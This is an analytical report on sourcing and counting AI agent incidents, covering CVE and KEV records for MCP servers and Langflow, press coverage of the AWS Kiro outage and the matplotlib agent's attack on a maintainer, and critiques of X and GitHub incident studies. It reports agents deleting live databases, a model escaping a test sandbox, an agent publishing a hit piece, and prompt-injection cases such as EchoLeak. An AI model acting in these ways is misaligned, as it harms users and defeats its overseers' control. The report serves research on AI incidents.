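Scanning code directly produces much higher numbers. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) ran analysis tools on 222 MCP server projects and found at least one weakness in 191 of them. These results are automated warnings, and an attacker may be unable to reach the flagged code. They don't belong in a collection of vulnerabilities until someone has confirmed them, but they suggest that a server may have no CVE record only because nobody has examined it.

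The two MCP studies agree much more closely on the kind of flaw than on the number of flaws. He et al. attribute 75 percent of their records to poor input checking, and Shi et al. put 81 percent of theirs in a similar group, where untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation such as running a command. Because the two samples are so different, this agreement is more useful than either study's total.

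### A peak that never happened

He and colleagues' chart of flaws by month peaks in January 2025, with 14 of the 24 records, because of the way they processed dates. For 20 of the records, their data had only a year, and their software turned "2025" into 1 January 2025. The peak should make a reader suspicious because MCP was only about two months old at the time.

The paper explains this, but then describes January 2026, with seven records, as the next clear burst. That burst is mostly an artifact too. Only four records had a more exact date, and three of those fall in September and December 2025, so the software must also have assigned the month for at least six of the seven January records.

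The mistake is easy to avoid, because official CVE records include the publication time to the second. If a collector has only a year for an event, the month field should stay empty. Leaving such records out of a monthly chart is better than putting them all in January.

### What the list misses or misstates for agents

Many agents run on their provider's servers, where users have nothing to patch and the provider has less reason to publish a record. The CVE Program's 2024 rules let identifiers be assigned regardless of the type of technology, and We Speak CVE, the program's podcast, mentioned cloud services and AI as examples. In June 2024 Microsoft announced in *Toward greater transparency* that it would assign identifiers to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to do anything. That policy is probably why EchoLeak has a CVE record.

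Microsoft's promise covers only critical flaws, and other providers have their own policies. The CVE Program's rules recommend disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm or when outsiders need to act, but they don't require it. A provider can therefore fix a flaw in a hosted agent without telling anyone and without breaking the rules. A collector can find the flaws in hosted services that do have a record by searching the CVE list for the tag "exclusively-hosted-service".

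A larger gap is that a collector is unlikely to find cases where an agent caused harm without a security flaw. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, or as conditions that allow a violation of a security policy. Nobody exploited anything when Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. Such a case could still get an identifier, since someone could argue that the agent's access to live data during a code freeze allowed a violation of policy, and CNAs are supposed to assign an identifier when they can't decide.

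Several more specific rules also keep agent failures off the list:

| What happens | Likely result | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A user turns off an agent's approval prompts, as the manual allows, and it deletes files | No identifier | Well-documented changes by an authorized user are not vulnerabilities |
| An agent comes with approval prompts off, and the manual doesn't mention it | Identifier | Surprising or undocumented default settings are vulnerabilities |
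| An attacker gets instructions past a filter for prompt injection | Probably no identifier | Bypassing an inherently imperfect detection method doesn't count, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective |
| A criminal publishes a malicious add-on for agents | Probably no identifier | General-purpose malicious code is not a vulnerability, although a legitimate product that someone has tampered with may be |
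| A company's internal agent escapes from a test | No identifier for the agent | Products that were never publicly available should not get one |

The last rule would apply to the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Public software that the agents exploited on the way could still get a CVE record, but the record would describe the software's flaw and might not mention the agents.

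The number of records is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. CNAs should assign a separate identifier to each flaw that a programmer could fix independently. He and colleagues list three identifiers for mcp-server-git, Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git. One of the flaws let an attacker reach files outside the permitted project, and another let an attacker run commands. An attack that used both would be one incident with two CVE records.

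Conversely, products that share the same faulty code must share one identifier. The official TypeScript SDK for MCP had a flaw that let a malicious web page reach services on a user's own computer. Many other projects use the SDK, but the flaw has a single record, CVE-2025-66414, and installing the corrected SDK doesn't count as fixing a new vulnerability in each project. A flaw in one obscure server therefore has the same weight in a count of records as a flaw that reached many products.

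As He and colleagues point out, an attacker can exploit most of the server flaws without involving a language model, which is also true of the flaw in nginx-ui. A collection should classify the AI component as the target in these cases, unless a source describes an agent taking the harmful step.

### How far to trust a severity score

Even trained people often disagree about CVSS scores. The score runs from 0 to 10 and combines several ratings, such as how difficult the attack is and whether a user has to do something for it to work. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated some very common types of flaw inconsistently. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants rescored flaws from the main study, and 68 percent of them changed their severity ratings. Some of the variation therefore comes from individual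 scorers, not only from differences between organizations.

Attacks on agents give scorers more room to disagree. In an attack like EchoLeak, the victim must ask the assistant an ordinary question before the malicious email takes effect. One scorer might count this as user interaction, which lowers the score, while another might not, because the victim only used the product as intended.

NIST's change makes such disagreements harder to see. When the NVD also scored every flaw, readers could compare its score with the maker's. Now the only score will often come from the company that makes the product. That score may still be correct, but a collection should record who gave it and which version of CVSS they used.

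In a large sample, a mistake in scoring one record matters less than how the records were chosen. He et al. found that 87.5 percent of their 24 records had a high or critical rating. They consider this high compared with software in general, and suggest the reason is that MCP servers often have privileged access to files and databases. This is plausible, but researchers are also more likely to request a CVE identifier for a serious flaw than for a trivial one, and one of the 24 records is for a sound driver, not an MCP server. With so few records, moving three into or out of the high and critical ratings would change the figure by 12.5 percentage points.

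A severity score describes how bad an attack could be, so even a score of 9.8 is not evidence that anyone was harmed.

### Evidence that someone exploited a flaw

The best place to look for evidence of real attacks is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. CISA has required each entry to have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. It has accepted failed attempts, including attacks on decoy systems, as evidence of exploitation, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone suffered a loss.

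Langflow, a popular tool for building AI agents, is in the catalog at least twice. CISA added one of its flaws, CVE-2026-33017, in March 2026. *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026) reports that versions before 1.9.0 accepted Python code at a public address without requiring a login, and ran it without isolating it from the rest of the system.

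CISA added a second flaw, CVE-2026-9198, at the start of August. According to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026), it affects versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 and, like the first, lets an attacker run code without logging in, in this case by combining several API functions. A company that had installed version 1.9.0 to fix the first flaw was therefore still exposed to the second.

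The March flaw has a score of 9.3, and *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws* (Paganini, 2026) gives the August one 9.8. The August flaw may be no worse, because the same ratings can produce 9.8 in version 3.1 of CVSS and 9.3 in version 4.0.

The two entries are good evidence that attackers used these flaws. They don't identify the victims. They also don't show that any agent built with Langflow misbehaved, because the attacker takes over the server the agents run on. Under AIR's questions, the AI component was the target. A collection should record each as an attack or attempt in use with unknown harm, and create a record of realized harm only if a victim or investigator describes a loss. News articles about the same KEV entry don't independently confirm it, since they all repeat CISA's finding.

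A flaw's absence from the catalog is much weaker evidence than its presence. CISA can add only what someone has noticed and reported, and a flaw without a CVE identifier isn't eligible. Flaws in hosted agents are especially likely to be missing, because the provider holds the logs and customers may have no remedy to apply. CISA also enters an exploitation status in many CVE records, as it did for EchoLeak, but "none" may mean only that CISA knew of no attack when it made the entry.

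Collectors therefore need to check both sources more than once. A collection could have listed the March Langflow flaw as an ordinary vulnerability one week and as an exploited one the next. Collectors should save the date CISA added a flaw to its list, but they shouldn't use it as the date of the attack, which may have happened weeks earlier.

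## Using press reports

Journalists cover failures that advisories and CVE records leave out, and they can talk to people who would never publish an account themselves. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had been involved in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, two months earlier. AWS wrote an internal report on the outage but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Without the newspaper's sources, every incident collection would probably have missed the case.

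Press reports vary greatly in how much the reporter has found out. The best use documents or witnesses that the reporter found. For example, Nolan (2026) interviewed the engineer Alexey Grigorev for the Fortune article *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted his website's live systems and years of course data, which he later recovered. Other stories are based on a company's statement, a user's post, a vendor's press release or another outlet's article.

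The attribution usually shows whether a claim comes from the reporter's own work or from another source. Phrases such as "told Fortune" and "documents viewed by" point to the reporter's own work, while "according to an analysis by" often introduces a vendor's figures.

Many articles mix their own reporting with claims repeated from other outlets, so collectors need to trace each claim separately. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh wrote a Reuters story on the AWS outage after an Amazon spokesperson confirmed it to the news agency, but they relied on the Financial Times for the claim that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Their story is therefore a second source for the outage but adds no evidence for the deletion.

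### Tracing a claim to its first source

To trace a claim to its original source, a researcher can start with the words that attribute it and follow the link, if there is one. If there isn't, they can search for an unusual phrase from the claim and sort the results by date. Searching for "delete and recreate the environment" turns up articles by GeekWire, The Decoder and Reuters, which all credit the Financial Times. The original source is whoever had direct knowledge, in this case four people whom the newspaper described as familiar with the matter.

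All these articles count as one source for the deletion. Likewise, ten articles based on one user's post are one source, since a mistake in the post would make all ten wrong. An eleventh article adds evidence only if its reporter asked someone new or saw a document.

Copying also introduces errors. Palyekar and colleagues wrote that the Financial Times had reported two outages in December, but GeekWire's and The Decoder's accounts of the article put only one in December and the other "in recent months". TechRadar wrote that user error with Amazon's AI tools had caused at least two AWS problems, which combines the newspaper's count with Amazon's explanation into a claim neither had made. The original article is behind a paywall, so collectors who can't read it should compare several outlets' accounts and treat any detail that differs as uncertain.

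### The AWS outage

Amazon answered the Financial Times in a public post on 20 February. The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested:

| Question | Financial Times, as GeekWire relays it | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What failed? | An AWS system, for 13 hours in mid-December | Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions; the interruption was "brief" |
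| What did the agent do? | Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment | No description |
| What was the cause? | Engineers let an agent act without human intervention | A user had misconfigured access controls, which could happen with any tool |
| Was there a second outage? | Yes, according to several employees | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

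Amazon said the cause was "user error" and "not AI", but its post does not deny that Kiro made the changes. A badly configured role (a set of permissions) can explain why the agent was able to delete the environment, but the agent may still have chosen to do it. Replit's agent likewise had access to a live database that it should not have been able to change.

The internal report could probably settle the rest if it showed the engineers' instructions to Kiro, the commands Kiro ran, the identity it used, and whether anyone approved the deletion. If an engineer ordered the deletion, the newspaper was wrong to say the agent "decided" on it. If Kiro chose it and nobody had to approve, Amazon's explanation is incomplete.

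Part of the dispute over the second outage is about where in Amazon it happened. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. The Financial Times had already included Amazon's statement that the outage did not affect a "customer-facing AWS service". Amazon's "entirely false" is therefore a denial that AWS was affected, but a reader could easily take it to mean that nothing happened.

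Either side could be biased. Amazon sells agents like Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the user. Nobody outside the newspaper can judge what its anonymous sources saw or why they talked. A collection can record the outage as confirmed and the agent's involvement as reported by four unnamed people and not denied, but it should keep the cause marked as "disputed".

A second dispute, over outages on Amazon's retail site, followed in March. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report of four severe incidents in one week. Nolan writes that CNBC and the Financial Times had both seen an internal document that originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that someone had deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the outages.

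This document is better evidence than an anonymous remark, because two news organizations saw it. It shows that someone at Amazon considered AI a factor, but the deletion could have been concealment or the correction of a mistake. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said AI-written code played no part in any of them. On this evidence, the four outages would add at most one record to a collection, coded under AIR's scheme as a person acting on AI output.

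### The matplotlib case and the invented quotations

Most of the evidence in the matplotlib case was public from the start. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, identified the account as an AI agent and rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him for prejudice, as Willison (2026) described at the time. Anyone could read the GitHub discussion, the agent's post and Shambaugh's own description of what happened.

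The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack on 13 February. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh, the maintainer, wrote that the article attributed sentences to him that he had never written, and that Ars had not contacted him. His blog blocks AI agents from reading it, so he guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot for quotations and it had invented some when it could not open the page.

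Ars retracted the article. Editor-in-chief Ken Fisher confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations and wrote that a review of recent work had found no other cases (404 Media quotes his note). Ars later dismissed one of the reporters, according to a Futurism article that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

AIR's rule that every record needs a word-for-word quotation would not have prevented this error. A curator could have met the rule by copying Shambaugh's supposed words from Ars, even though he never said them. When the speaker's own text is public, collectors should quote from that text.

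The original pages are still the evidence for the agent's attack, so the retraction doesn't cast doubt on it. The retraction concerns a second event, in which people published false AI output. The AI Incident Database has a separate entry for the retraction. The OECD's automated monitor also has one, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), but dates it 3 March, 18 days after the article appeared. Neither entry should be used as a record of the attack on Shambaugh.

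Even Shambaugh, the person closest to the event, didn't know how independently the agent had acted. He first said it had written the attack "autonomously", but in the same post he accepted that someone might have told it to retaliate. The other possibility he saw was that the attack arose from the agent's "soul" document, a file describing its personality that both its owner and the agent can edit.

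The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment, according to a copy of Shambaugh's follow-up post on Longterm Wiki. The operator did not explain why the agent had kept running for six days after the attack. An anonymous operator has good reason to play down any instruction to attack, so collectors should record the agent's level of autonomy as "unknown" unless logs or the agent's original instructions become available.

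### "Tens of thousands" of incidents

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios on 26 September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents". Unnamed sources told Axios that the companies' models "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic". Mills added that some of the incidents came from tests meant to provoke misbehavior, some were failed attempts, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm.

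According to a later passage in the article, the number could be so large because companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small share of bad runs adds up. For example, if 5 percent of 400,000 test runs had a problem, there would be 20,000 "incidents" even if none of them affected an outsider. Mills also cites Anthropic's finding that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox (a closed test environment) in 1.5 percent of runs, but in those tests the model could not complete its task without escaping.

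Other outlets soon repeated the story. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) kept nearly all the qualifications. Small changes altered the meaning in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. Digital Trends said that Axios had relied on unnamed sources, but left out that most incidents had no known harm. The AI critic Gary Marcus also used the figure in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026).

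| Who repeated it | Wording | Difference from Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Anews | "A new report released Sunday" | The "report" was the Axios article, published on Saturday evening in Washington, when it was already Sunday in Turkey |
| Asianet Newsable | "evaluators considered problematic" | Axios wrote "would consider", so evaluators may not have judged these cases |
| Tom's Hardware | "most yet to cause real-world harm" | "Not known to have caused" harm becomes harm that is still to come |
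| Free Press Journal | "security breaches" that "have increased rapidly" | Axios included failed attempts and did not report a recent rise |
| Digital Trends | "self-improving using messages left by other AI agents" | Axios listed "self-prompting" and message boards as separate behaviors |
| Marcus | "incident toll has risen" | "Toll" suggests damage, and "risen" suggests an earlier count of the same thing |

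The wording began to change with Axios, which used "security incidents" in its headline for what the text described as steps that evaluators would consider problematic. Marcus did quote the sentence about harm, and asked a fair question about the incidents that "most" excludes.

The six repeats add no evidence for the number. A collection should keep the Axios story as a lead but count no incidents from it. To create records, a collector would need to know what the investigators counted as one incident, how many happened outside tests and which ones affected someone. Some of these incidents may already be in the collection, since Mills mentions incidents that OpenAI had disclosed.

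Anonymous sources can be more useful when a reporter states the limits of what they know. Reuters, for example, cited three anonymous sources in its report on OpenAI's review of old logs for further incidents, and said it could not determine how many there were or exactly when they had happened. A collector can learn from the report what to look for, and other outlets have no number to exaggerate.

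### What becomes news

The AWS outage shows that an incident involving a famous company and an AI agent can get heavy press coverage even if it does little damage. Amazon said that one cost-tracking tool failed in one region and that no customer asked about it. GeekWire reported that the region was in mainland China and that the story had been the top item on Techmeme, a site that ranks technology news, for seven hours. Quinn (2026), a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, argues in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that an ordinary outage gets only a short notice on AWS's status page. He could not recall AWS ever publishing a rebuttal over one, as it did here. Amazon's rebuttal itself became news, which added to the coverage.

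Novelty also affects which incidents get reported. Shambaugh called the attack on him the first of its kind, and several reporters contacted him within days. They might not be interested in the hundredth such attack on a volunteer. One failure can also draw attention to others, as when Nolan's article on Grigorev's database went on to discuss Amazon's outages. A cluster of stories in one month may therefore reflect editors' interest as well as a rise in failures.

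These cases fit the earlier warnings that press-based collections favor sudden, dramatic events and large English-speaking companies. But they can't show how many similar cases never became news. To measure how the press selects cases, researchers would need a list of failures from outside the press, such as several companies' internal logs, and could then check which failures reached the news and in which languages. Until someone does this for agents, a collector can at least search in other languages and look for smaller companies by name.

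### Vendors' statistics as news

News articles also include figures from companies that sell protection or monitoring. Channel Dive reports that StackGen, which sells a platform for running software systems, analyzed almost 180,000 public records. StackGen found that AI accounted for one in ten security, privacy and operational incidents, and that AI incidents had increased sixfold in three years. It also counted at least nine documented cases since 2025 in which agents wiped data, deleted databases or destroyed live systems.

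The count of nine cases is the most useful of these figures, because an outsider with the list could check each case. That is one case for every 20,000 records, so almost all of the "one in ten" must be something else. Some may be ordinary outages at AI companies, since StackGen also reports how long "AI provider" businesses take to fix incidents. A reader who remembers only that AI causes a tenth of incidents could easily think that thousands of agents had deleted databases.

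*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, examined more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and kept 344 as verified cases relevant to businesses. Of 137 cases with real-world damage, 65 involved deleted data or destroyed code. That is seven times StackGen's minimum for a broadly similar kind of failure. The two counts cover different periods, but the gap probably owes more to where each company searched and what it accepted as a documented case.

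Cyera's categories are also hard to reconcile. It reports 188 incidents in which AI systems caused "direct organizational harm" without an attacker, but only 137 cases with real-world damage. It may define harm more broadly than damage, but anyone quoting either figure needs to know the difference. Cyera also found that in almost all of the deletions, a coding agent could run destructive commands without anyone having to confirm them. This is plausible and fits Grigorev's case, but public sources usually don't reveal whether a safeguard was in place, so the claim needs checking against the individual cases.

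Some vendor figures in the news count issues rather than incidents. Nolan cites a study by the code-review company CodeRabbit that found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code, and research by the security company Apiiro that found roughly ten times as many security issues among developers who used AI. The two measure different things, and neither shows that an agent harmed anyone.

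When a press report quotes a vendor's incident figure, the vendor's original report should be checked for the list of cases, the definition of an incident and the period covered. If it doesn't list the cases, the figure should be recorded as a claim about the vendor's data and not added to other totals. If it does, the cases are leads, and each should be traced to its own source.

### What a press report may support in a record

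| What the article contains | What to enter |
|---|---|
| A document that the reporter has seen | What it states, who wrote it and whether a later version differs |
| A named witness | What the witness could have seen, with any guess about the cause marked as a guess |
| Unnamed sources | Their claims at medium confidence or lower, with the number of sources and their position if the reporter gives them |
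| A company's confirmation | Only the facts that the company confirmed, in its own wording |
| A quotation from a public post | The words in the original post, with a link to it |
| A total without a definition or a list | A lead, and no incidents |
| A claim credited to another outlet | A link to the first outlet, with no increase in confidence |

Each record should name the first source of every important claim, so that if the source issues a correction, the collector can find all the records that depend on it. Reports that repeat a claim often aren't updated when the original is corrected. Amazon complained in March that other outlets kept repeating claims about its retail outages after the Financial Times had corrected some of them. This is Amazon's account, so a collector should check the corrections in the Financial Times itself.

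As with a company's disclosure, it helps to keep a copy of the article, because a retraction can remove the text. Ars replaced its story with a notice, and Shambaugh had to link to an archived copy to show what the story had contained. It also helps to recheck the page whenever anyone named in it responds. GeekWire added the AWS spokesperson's explanation of the second outage as a marked update, which anyone who read only the first version would have missed.

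Collectors should follow the people involved as well as the outlet, since Shambaugh reported the operator's appearance on his own blog. If an outlet withdraws an article, collectors should keep it in the record with the date and the label "withdrawn", so that nobody later finds a copy and adds it as new evidence. They should then look for another source for each detail that came only from that article, and delete the details that no other source supports.

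## Searching forums, social media and issue trackers

Many agent failures harm only one person, involve no attacker and leave no flaw to patch, so they become public only if that person posts about them. In one GitHub report, a developer had asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a development project. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data and created unnecessary duplicates of other services. The developer noticed six months later, after receiving a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. A journalist would be unlikely to cover this, and it wouldn't qualify for a CVE record.

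Users' reports can reveal failures that are missing from academic research and incident databases. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) screened 68,816 papers and kept 185 on the safety of AI systems that write code. None of the 185 dealt with agents that destroy files or data without permission, but 134 of the 547 failures they confirmed on GitHub were of this kind. *Scheming in the wild* reports that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents the study found on X.

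Everyday failures can also harm people who don't use an agent. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes a personal agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class in Australia so that its user could have the place. The user apparently didn't know about this, and the stranger might never have found out why they were removed.

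### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organization in London, ran the search of X. It defines scheming as covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of the system's developers or users. Its count also includes "scheming-related" behavior, which has to meet only one part of that definition, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction can qualify.

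The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain either a word for misbehavior or a strong reaction, and include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The search used more than 1,000 keywords for misbehavior, based on 175 terms such as "bypass" and "without permission". The reactions included "yikes", "wtf" and a skull emoji. These terms returned 3,391,950 posts.

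A cheap language model then rated each post's relevance as none, low, medium or high, with instructions to choose the higher rating when in doubt. After this filtering, 183,420 posts remained. The paper describes them with the same wording that defines a "high" rating, so the researchers probably discarded posts rated "medium", which report a specific worrying behavior with limited evidence. That would make the filter stricter than the instructions suggest.

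Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts and their images and scored each from 0 to 9, mainly for the strength of the evidence. A score of 4 meant that the post documented something unusual, but an innocent explanation remained plausible. A score of 5 meant that a transcript or screenshot made misbehavior the more likely explanation, though the evidence could be partial or the behavior minor. The researchers told the model to choose the lower score when uncertain, and to reject or mark down jokes, advertising, ordinary errors and behavior users had deliberately provoked. They kept the 895 posts that scored 5 or more.

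They merged posts about the same event in three stages:

1. Software compared summaries of the posts and grouped those with similar wording, which turned 895 posts into 809 groups.
2. It then joined groups that shared a product and a type of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if the posts fell within 60 days and had at least slightly similar wording. This left 690 groups.
3. A review of the groups with three or more posts joined two groups and split two others, for a total of 698 incidents. The paper calls this review manual, but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

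Merging posts was essential because 112 of the 895 were about one agent that had deleted a user's emails and ignored commands to stop. But the third stage introduced errors. It split a group of five posts about Replit into five incidents, although the paper's descriptions show only two events and a roundup of several agents' failures. One of the two events matches the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025, almost three months before the study period began, yet it counts as one incident in October and another in December.

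The reviewers split the Replit group partly because its posts spanned 93 days, but they kept together a group about a deleted home directory whose posts spanned 90 days. No one reviewed the smaller groups. According to the paper, the true total could be slightly higher or lower than 698.

The threshold matters much more. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. Stricter rules produce even shorter lists. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has 44 incidents. It includes only cases where an agent deliberately took steps clearly against its user's intention.

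### How well the scoring was tested

To test the scoring, two experts scored 52 posts, and nine language models then each scored the same posts three times. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts, and 0.77 between Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus, which was usually the average of their two scores.

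These results don't show that the model judges posts better than a person does. An average of two people's scores is less erratic than one person's, so it is easier to agree with. The researchers also picked the best of nine models and reported its result on the same 52 posts, which tends to overstate how well the chosen model performs.

A more serious problem is that the researchers selected the 52 posts to include examples of every behavior they were looking for. In the real data, only about one post in 200 scored 5 or more. If Opus 4.6 wrongly gave such a score to one post in 400, it would produce about 459 false cases, more than half of the 895. A test on 52 posts can't detect errors that rare. The researchers did read many of the highest-scoring incidents, but a better test would have been for people to score a random sample of the 895 and report how many they rejected.

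### From 16,586 GitHub issues to 547 failures

Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues from the trackers of 13 code models and coding tools. Three language models voted on whether each issue was relevant, and 789 passed. Three people then read all 789 and confirmed 547 as safety failures. They rejected setup errors, feature requests that users had presented as safety concerns, and bugs without practical consequences.

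"Confirmed" here means that the readers judged an issue to describe a safety failure, not that they verified the user's story. After training on 100 issues, two of the readers categorized new ones almost exactly as the first author had, with kappas of 0.93 and 1.00 on sets of 30 and 39 issues. This shows that they applied the categories consistently, but they could have done the same with invented stories.

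Some of the 547 are not incidents in the sense used here. In one, an agent relied on an eight-day-old file and proposed deleting working code to rebuild a login system that already existed. The paper uses this as an example of lost functionality, but it was a near miss. Another 41 involve insecure coding practices, which are vulnerabilities rather than incidents unless somebody exploited them.

The study rated the severity of 326 of the 547 failures (60 percent) as high or critical. Critical failures cause immediate, irreversible harm, such as the $2,400 bill, while high-severity failures cause serious harm that can be undone with a lot of work. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that "autonomous agents rarely fail safely", but their data can't show this, because users seldom report small losses or agents that stopped safely.

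The results may also reflect one product more than coding agents in general. All 19 issues that the paper cites by number come from Claude Code's tracker. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the concentration in a few tools to those tools' popularity. According to the methods section, they also excluded six agent frameworks because the frameworks' trackers mostly contained problems with interfaces and setup, but according to an appendix, they applied the same filters to all 19 systems.

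### What the filters kept and what they may have lost

| Stage | Posts on X | Share kept | GitHub issues | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 3,391,950 | | 16,586 | |
| Passed screening by models | 183,420 | 5.4% | 789 | 4.8% |
| Accepted (by Opus 4.6 on X, by people on GitHub) | 895 | 0.5% | 547 | 69% |
| After merging | 698 | 78% | No separate figure | |
| Overall yield | 1 in 4,860 | | 1 in 30 | |

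The overall yields differ so much mainly because of the material being searched. Everything in an issue tracker is about one tool, whereas the search of X could pick up any post with an image that contained the words "AI" and "problem". Issue trackers are therefore the better place for a small team to start.

Neither study measured how many genuine reports its filters discarded. The first model dropped about 3.2 million posts from X, and the vote dropped 15,797 GitHub issues. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that their method prioritizes excluding false cases over finding every true one.

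A collector can estimate how many genuine failures they discarded by reading a random sample of the rejects. If 2 percent of the discarded GitHub issues were genuine, the study would have missed 316 failures, and a sample of 300 rejects would contain about six of them. If the sample contained none, the collector could be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the rejects were genuine, or fewer than 160 failures.

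The same check is harder on X, because even one genuine post in 10,000 rejects would mean about 320 missed posts. Ruling that out would take a sample of around 30,000 rejects. It takes less work to sample mainly from the posts that narrowly failed, and to run some known cases through the filters to see how many pass.

Other gaps come from where and how the researchers searched. The study of X used English search terms and excluded posts without an image or a shared conversation, however detailed they were. Neither study searched Reddit, where the researchers who studied X expect to find many more cases. Both samples lean heavily toward programmers, so they contain little about agents that book travel or help in a clinic.

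Neither study counted the sessions in which agents caused no trouble, so neither can give a failure rate.

### Did incidents rise fivefold?

The best-known result of the X study is a 4.9-fold rise in incidents, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. The study also tested whether people were simply talking more about AI. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to about 53,450, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Neither increase is large enough to explain the rise in incidents.

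They also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts, which gave a growth rate of about 47 percent a month. When they controlled for both kinds of post, the growth coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008 a day, or about 27 percent a month. More talk about AI therefore accounts for part of the rise, but most of it remains and is unlikely to be due to chance.

These controls don't measure how many people use agents. If five times as many people used the same agents in the same way, incidents would rise about fivefold even if the agents behaved no worse. The paper accepts wider use as a possible explanation. An expert quoted by Common Dreams expected exaggerated marketing to lead more people to use AI for riskier tasks, which would also increase incidents even if the agents behaved no worse.

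New products could also explain much of the rise. OpenClaw, a program that lets people give an AI agent access to services such as email and WhatsApp, came out in November 2025 and went viral early in 2026, according to 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things*. It may have caused few incidents in the first month of the study and many in the last. The paper doesn't break the rise down by product, so it would be useful to repeat the calculation without OpenClaw.

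Posting habits may have changed too. The attack on a matplotlib maintainer became public in the study's last month, and the attention it received may have encouraged others to post about their own agents. Users may also have learned to document failures better. Because most incidents scored exactly 5, slightly clearer screenshots could have raised many posts from 4 to 5. The share of screened posts that scored 5 or more tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, but either worse agent behavior or better evidence could explain the increase.

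How the researchers collected posts could exaggerate the rise a little. Their search terms include Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched on 28 January 2026, so the list can't have been final before then. If they collected posts throughout the period, the search may have been wider in the later months. If they collected everything at the end, users had more time to delete the older posts. However, Opus 4.6 scored every post, so the rise can't come from a change of scoring model.

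In the GitHub data, Al Hasan and Biswas counted 47 failure labels in June 2025 and 100 in July. After that, the monthly count ranged from 99 in October to 182 in August, and it was 179 in December. The counts did not rise steadily, but they are only a partial comparison, because one issue can have several labels and the data end in January, before the month that accounts for nearly half of the X study's incidents.

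Later figures from X don't show a steady climb either. The original study found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now runs its search as the Loss of Control Observatory, and The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June. Unless the method has changed, the monthly count must have fallen by about half by June before rising again, so July's "record" may be only slightly above the level in early spring.

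The share of screened posts that report incidents doesn't show how often AI schemes, because the posts are not a sample of conversations with AI. Many repeat or discuss the same story, and the millions of uneventful sessions that nobody posted about are missing. The journalist Bordoloi overlooked this when he criticized the study in an opinion piece for the Indian site Sify. He calculated that the 698 incidents are about 0.39 percent of the 183,420 screened posts, and concluded that AI shows no scheming the other 99.61 percent of the time. He is right that a random sample of ordinary conversations would give a better estimate, but the 100 users he suggests would be too few to find rare failures.

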